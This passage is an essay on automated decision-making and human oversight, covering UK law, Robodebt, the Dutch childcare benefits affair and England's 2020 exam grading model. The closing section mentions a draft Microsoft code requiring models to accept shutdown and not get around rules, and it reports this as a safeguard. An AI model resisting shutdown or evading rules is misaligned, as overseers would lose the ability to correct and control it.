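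The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions alone, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards.

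In Britain, then, Ines's bank could let its software refuse her without relying on one of the old exceptions. A human would step in only if she asked afterwards. Green objects to this kind of right because people must use it after they have already been harmed, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. Marek would have more protection because a claim for sickness benefit involves health data. The Act keeps the restriction on automated decisions that use such data, although Parliament could still authorise them for reasons of substantial public interest.

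The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so signing off on a decision without considering it should not count. It doesn't define meaningful involvement, but ministers can do so by regulation for particular kinds of case. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because a decision falls outside the rules if the process includes an *opportunity* for a human to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer had a veto but was absent that day, the decision would meet this weaker test but hardly the first.

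Organisations seem to find the first test difficult. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government letting software make claims against its citizens. For years, the welfare agency had compared the incomes that people on benefits reported with the incomes that employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year, checking the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. An overview by the royal commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes what replaced these reviews.

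From 2016, the software asked people to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed their annual pay, it spread that pay evenly across the fortnights of the period their employer had given, which was often the whole year. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so averaging could create a debt the person didn't owe. Suppose Marek had lived in Australia, worked for half the year, and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings.

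| Part of the year | Marek's real pay per fortnight | Pay the software assumed | On benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | A$1,000 | A$500 | No |
| Last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$500 | Yes |

The software would calculate that he had hidden A$500 a fortnight and issue a demand for some of his benefit back, often with a 10 percent penalty. He might need payslips up to five years old to prove the calculation wrong, although the agency's website had told people to keep them for six months. The agency left its compliance division's telephone number off the first letters so that people would reply online, and the debt notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated.

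By late January 2017, the Robodebt software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the system calculated these debts and notified people of them. The commission also called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

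However, people chose the averaging and carried it out themselves before the software did. In 2015, the agency ran a pilot in which staff handled cases manually and used averaging whenever someone failed to respond. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commission's conclusion that the pilot's results meant 60 percent of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Nobody properly evaluated the pilot before the online system went live. A whistleblower later said that officers could not check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. The online system worked so badly that the agency had to bring in large numbers of staff, but averaging continued until November 2019.

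Having a person approve each debt would therefore have achieved little if that person had to apply the same rule and could not look at the evidence. The old officers were useful because they could telephone people and question employers. Automation did harm mainly by letting the agency apply a bad rule to many more people. After September 2016 the agency sent 20,000 notices a week, about fifty times the old rate of review. Compliance officers could not have made so many unfounded demands by hand.

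The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. It also paid about A$112 million in a first class action settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Holding individuals to account took longer. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development and later became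 prime minister. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

Both corruption findings were about deceiving other officials. Nobody was found corrupt for sending people false debts, but this was hardly a responsibility gap, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

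### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. The model sent the applications with the highest scores to an official for manual review and refused none itself, so on paper it was a decision aid with a human in charge.

The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who received a file was not told why it had scored so highly. The official knew only that the system had flagged the parent as suspicious, which is a poor basis for a fresh judgement. Because the model was trained on applications that the authority had already classed as correct or incorrect, officials' earlier suspicions could also affect the scores.

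People made most of the decisions that followed the score. Officials stopped payments while they investigated. If a parent had left out a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Over several years, this could add up to tens of thousands of euros. They also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Families lost their savings and sometimes their homes.

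The model was only one reason people of foreign origin were especially exposed. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had kept records it no longer needed of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. The tax authority had also used nationality to search for organised fraud. The regulator called its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it 2.75 million euros in 2021. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority.

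Human oversight failed in this case. Because the decisions were not fully automated, a ban on solely automated decisions would probably not have prevented the failure. The reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling might not have applied either, since a high score led to an investigation and not directly to a refusal. The human reviewer did not protect parents with foreign passports from the machine's bias, because she worked for an organisation that shared it.

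A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election, and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state offered at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim. As in Australia, taxpayers paid most of the cost, and it is hard to name anyone who was held personally responsible for a particular family's ruin.

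### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, the government cancelled the A-level exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and rank the pupils. Teachers' estimates were generous overall, so Ofqual developed a statistical model to keep grades in line with previous years.

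For large classes, the model did not use the teachers' estimates. It predicted how many pupils at the school should get each grade, based on the school's results over the previous three years and this year's pupils' results in earlier exams, then assigned the grades in order of rank. A brilliant pupil at a school that had rarely produced a top grade could therefore miss out on one because the model had predicted none for her school. When a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, there was too little data for this method, so pupils received the grades their teachers had estimated. Private schools tend to have small classes, so their pupils benefited from this more often.

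On 13 August pupils learned that the model had lowered nearly 40 percent of the teachers' estimates. They protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government gave every pupil the teacher's estimate unless the model's grade was higher.

Ofqual had argued that this was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers supplied the rankings, which mattered a great deal, but they could not choose or change the final grades, and nobody judged whether a particular pupil deserved a B. If a court had asked who determined the grades, as the CJEU later did about loans, it might well have concluded that the model did.

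Better human review would not have solved the problem, though. An exam board official reviewing a pupil's grade would have had no information about her beyond the model's data, except the teacher's estimate, which the model was meant to correct. The mistake came earlier, when ministers and the regulator prioritised keeping national results stable, which is a reasonable aim for a country but an odd way to judge a person. Grading pupils by their school's history is close to a pure case of what patients call being treated as an average.

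The pupils who protested had mostly received worse grades than their teachers had given them, so the protests don't prove that people reject decisions by machines. Using the teachers' grades was also better for nearly everyone, at least in the short run. After the reversal, about 38 percent of A-level grades in England were A or A*, compared with about 25 percent the year before. If the model had produced higher grades than the teachers, pupils might have protested against the teachers instead.

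The head of Ofqual resigned within two weeks, and the government removed the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education. The education secretary kept his job for another year. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, though the model had worked roughly as its designers intended.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

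The three cases give mixed support to Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks people mostly can't do the checking the rules expect, and that because everyone assumes they can, the rules make bad algorithms look safe to use.

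One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program called COMPAS when sentencing. The program predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried that the program might be inaccurate or biased, but thought judges' discretion would guard against this. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, in which case the program needs to be good enough to justify those changes. The court avoided asking whether it was by relying on the judge.

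Agencies can promote an algorithm for its strengths and then play down its role when criticized. Austria's employment service defended its use of an algorithm by praising the system's objectivity and precision. The algorithm helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

The Dutch affair fits Green's argument well, since officials reviewed the flagged files for years without stopping the injustice. Ofqual's defence of its model fits too. Robodebt fits less well, because the scheme was meant to eliminate human review of each debt, so that review could not have reassured anyone, and the officers it replaced had done something useful. Green himself mentions a study of child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

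Another reply is that a human is there to do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine possible roles, including justifying a decision, protecting the person's dignity and slowing the process down. A caseworker who never improves a decision could still listen to Marek and explain the result to him. This is a good reason to keep her, but it doesn't support a law that justifies her role as a safeguard against mistakes. It also applies only if she has the time and information to do these things.

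Green would keep human review but add "institutional oversight", under which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human review works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had seen this justification and a democratic body had approved it. If the algorithm was not good enough to use without constant correction, the agency would have to improve it or drop it.

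Institutions can fail as badly as individual reviewers. Cabinet approved Robodebt, but the proposal didn't mention averaging. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials misled him and he was satisfied that the debts were accurate. When tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual cases, the agency corrected those cases and kept using averaging in others. In England, Ofqual consulted the public on its general approach in April 2020 but did not publish the full details of the model until results day.

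Green could answer that these failures all depended on secrecy, and that his proposal would require publication beforehand. A table like the one above would have shown any casual worker what was wrong with averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended a clear path to review for everyone affected, business rules and algorithms open to independent experts, and a body with power to audit automated decisions. For a model that learns from data, an agency would also have to publish error rates, including rates for groups such as people with foreign passports.

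### Human control of more capable AI

Companies and governments now apply the same principle to AI that can carry out long tasks by itself. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

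Two months later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both countries keep to it, "involved" could mean that a commander studies each target or that he approves a hundred in an hour.
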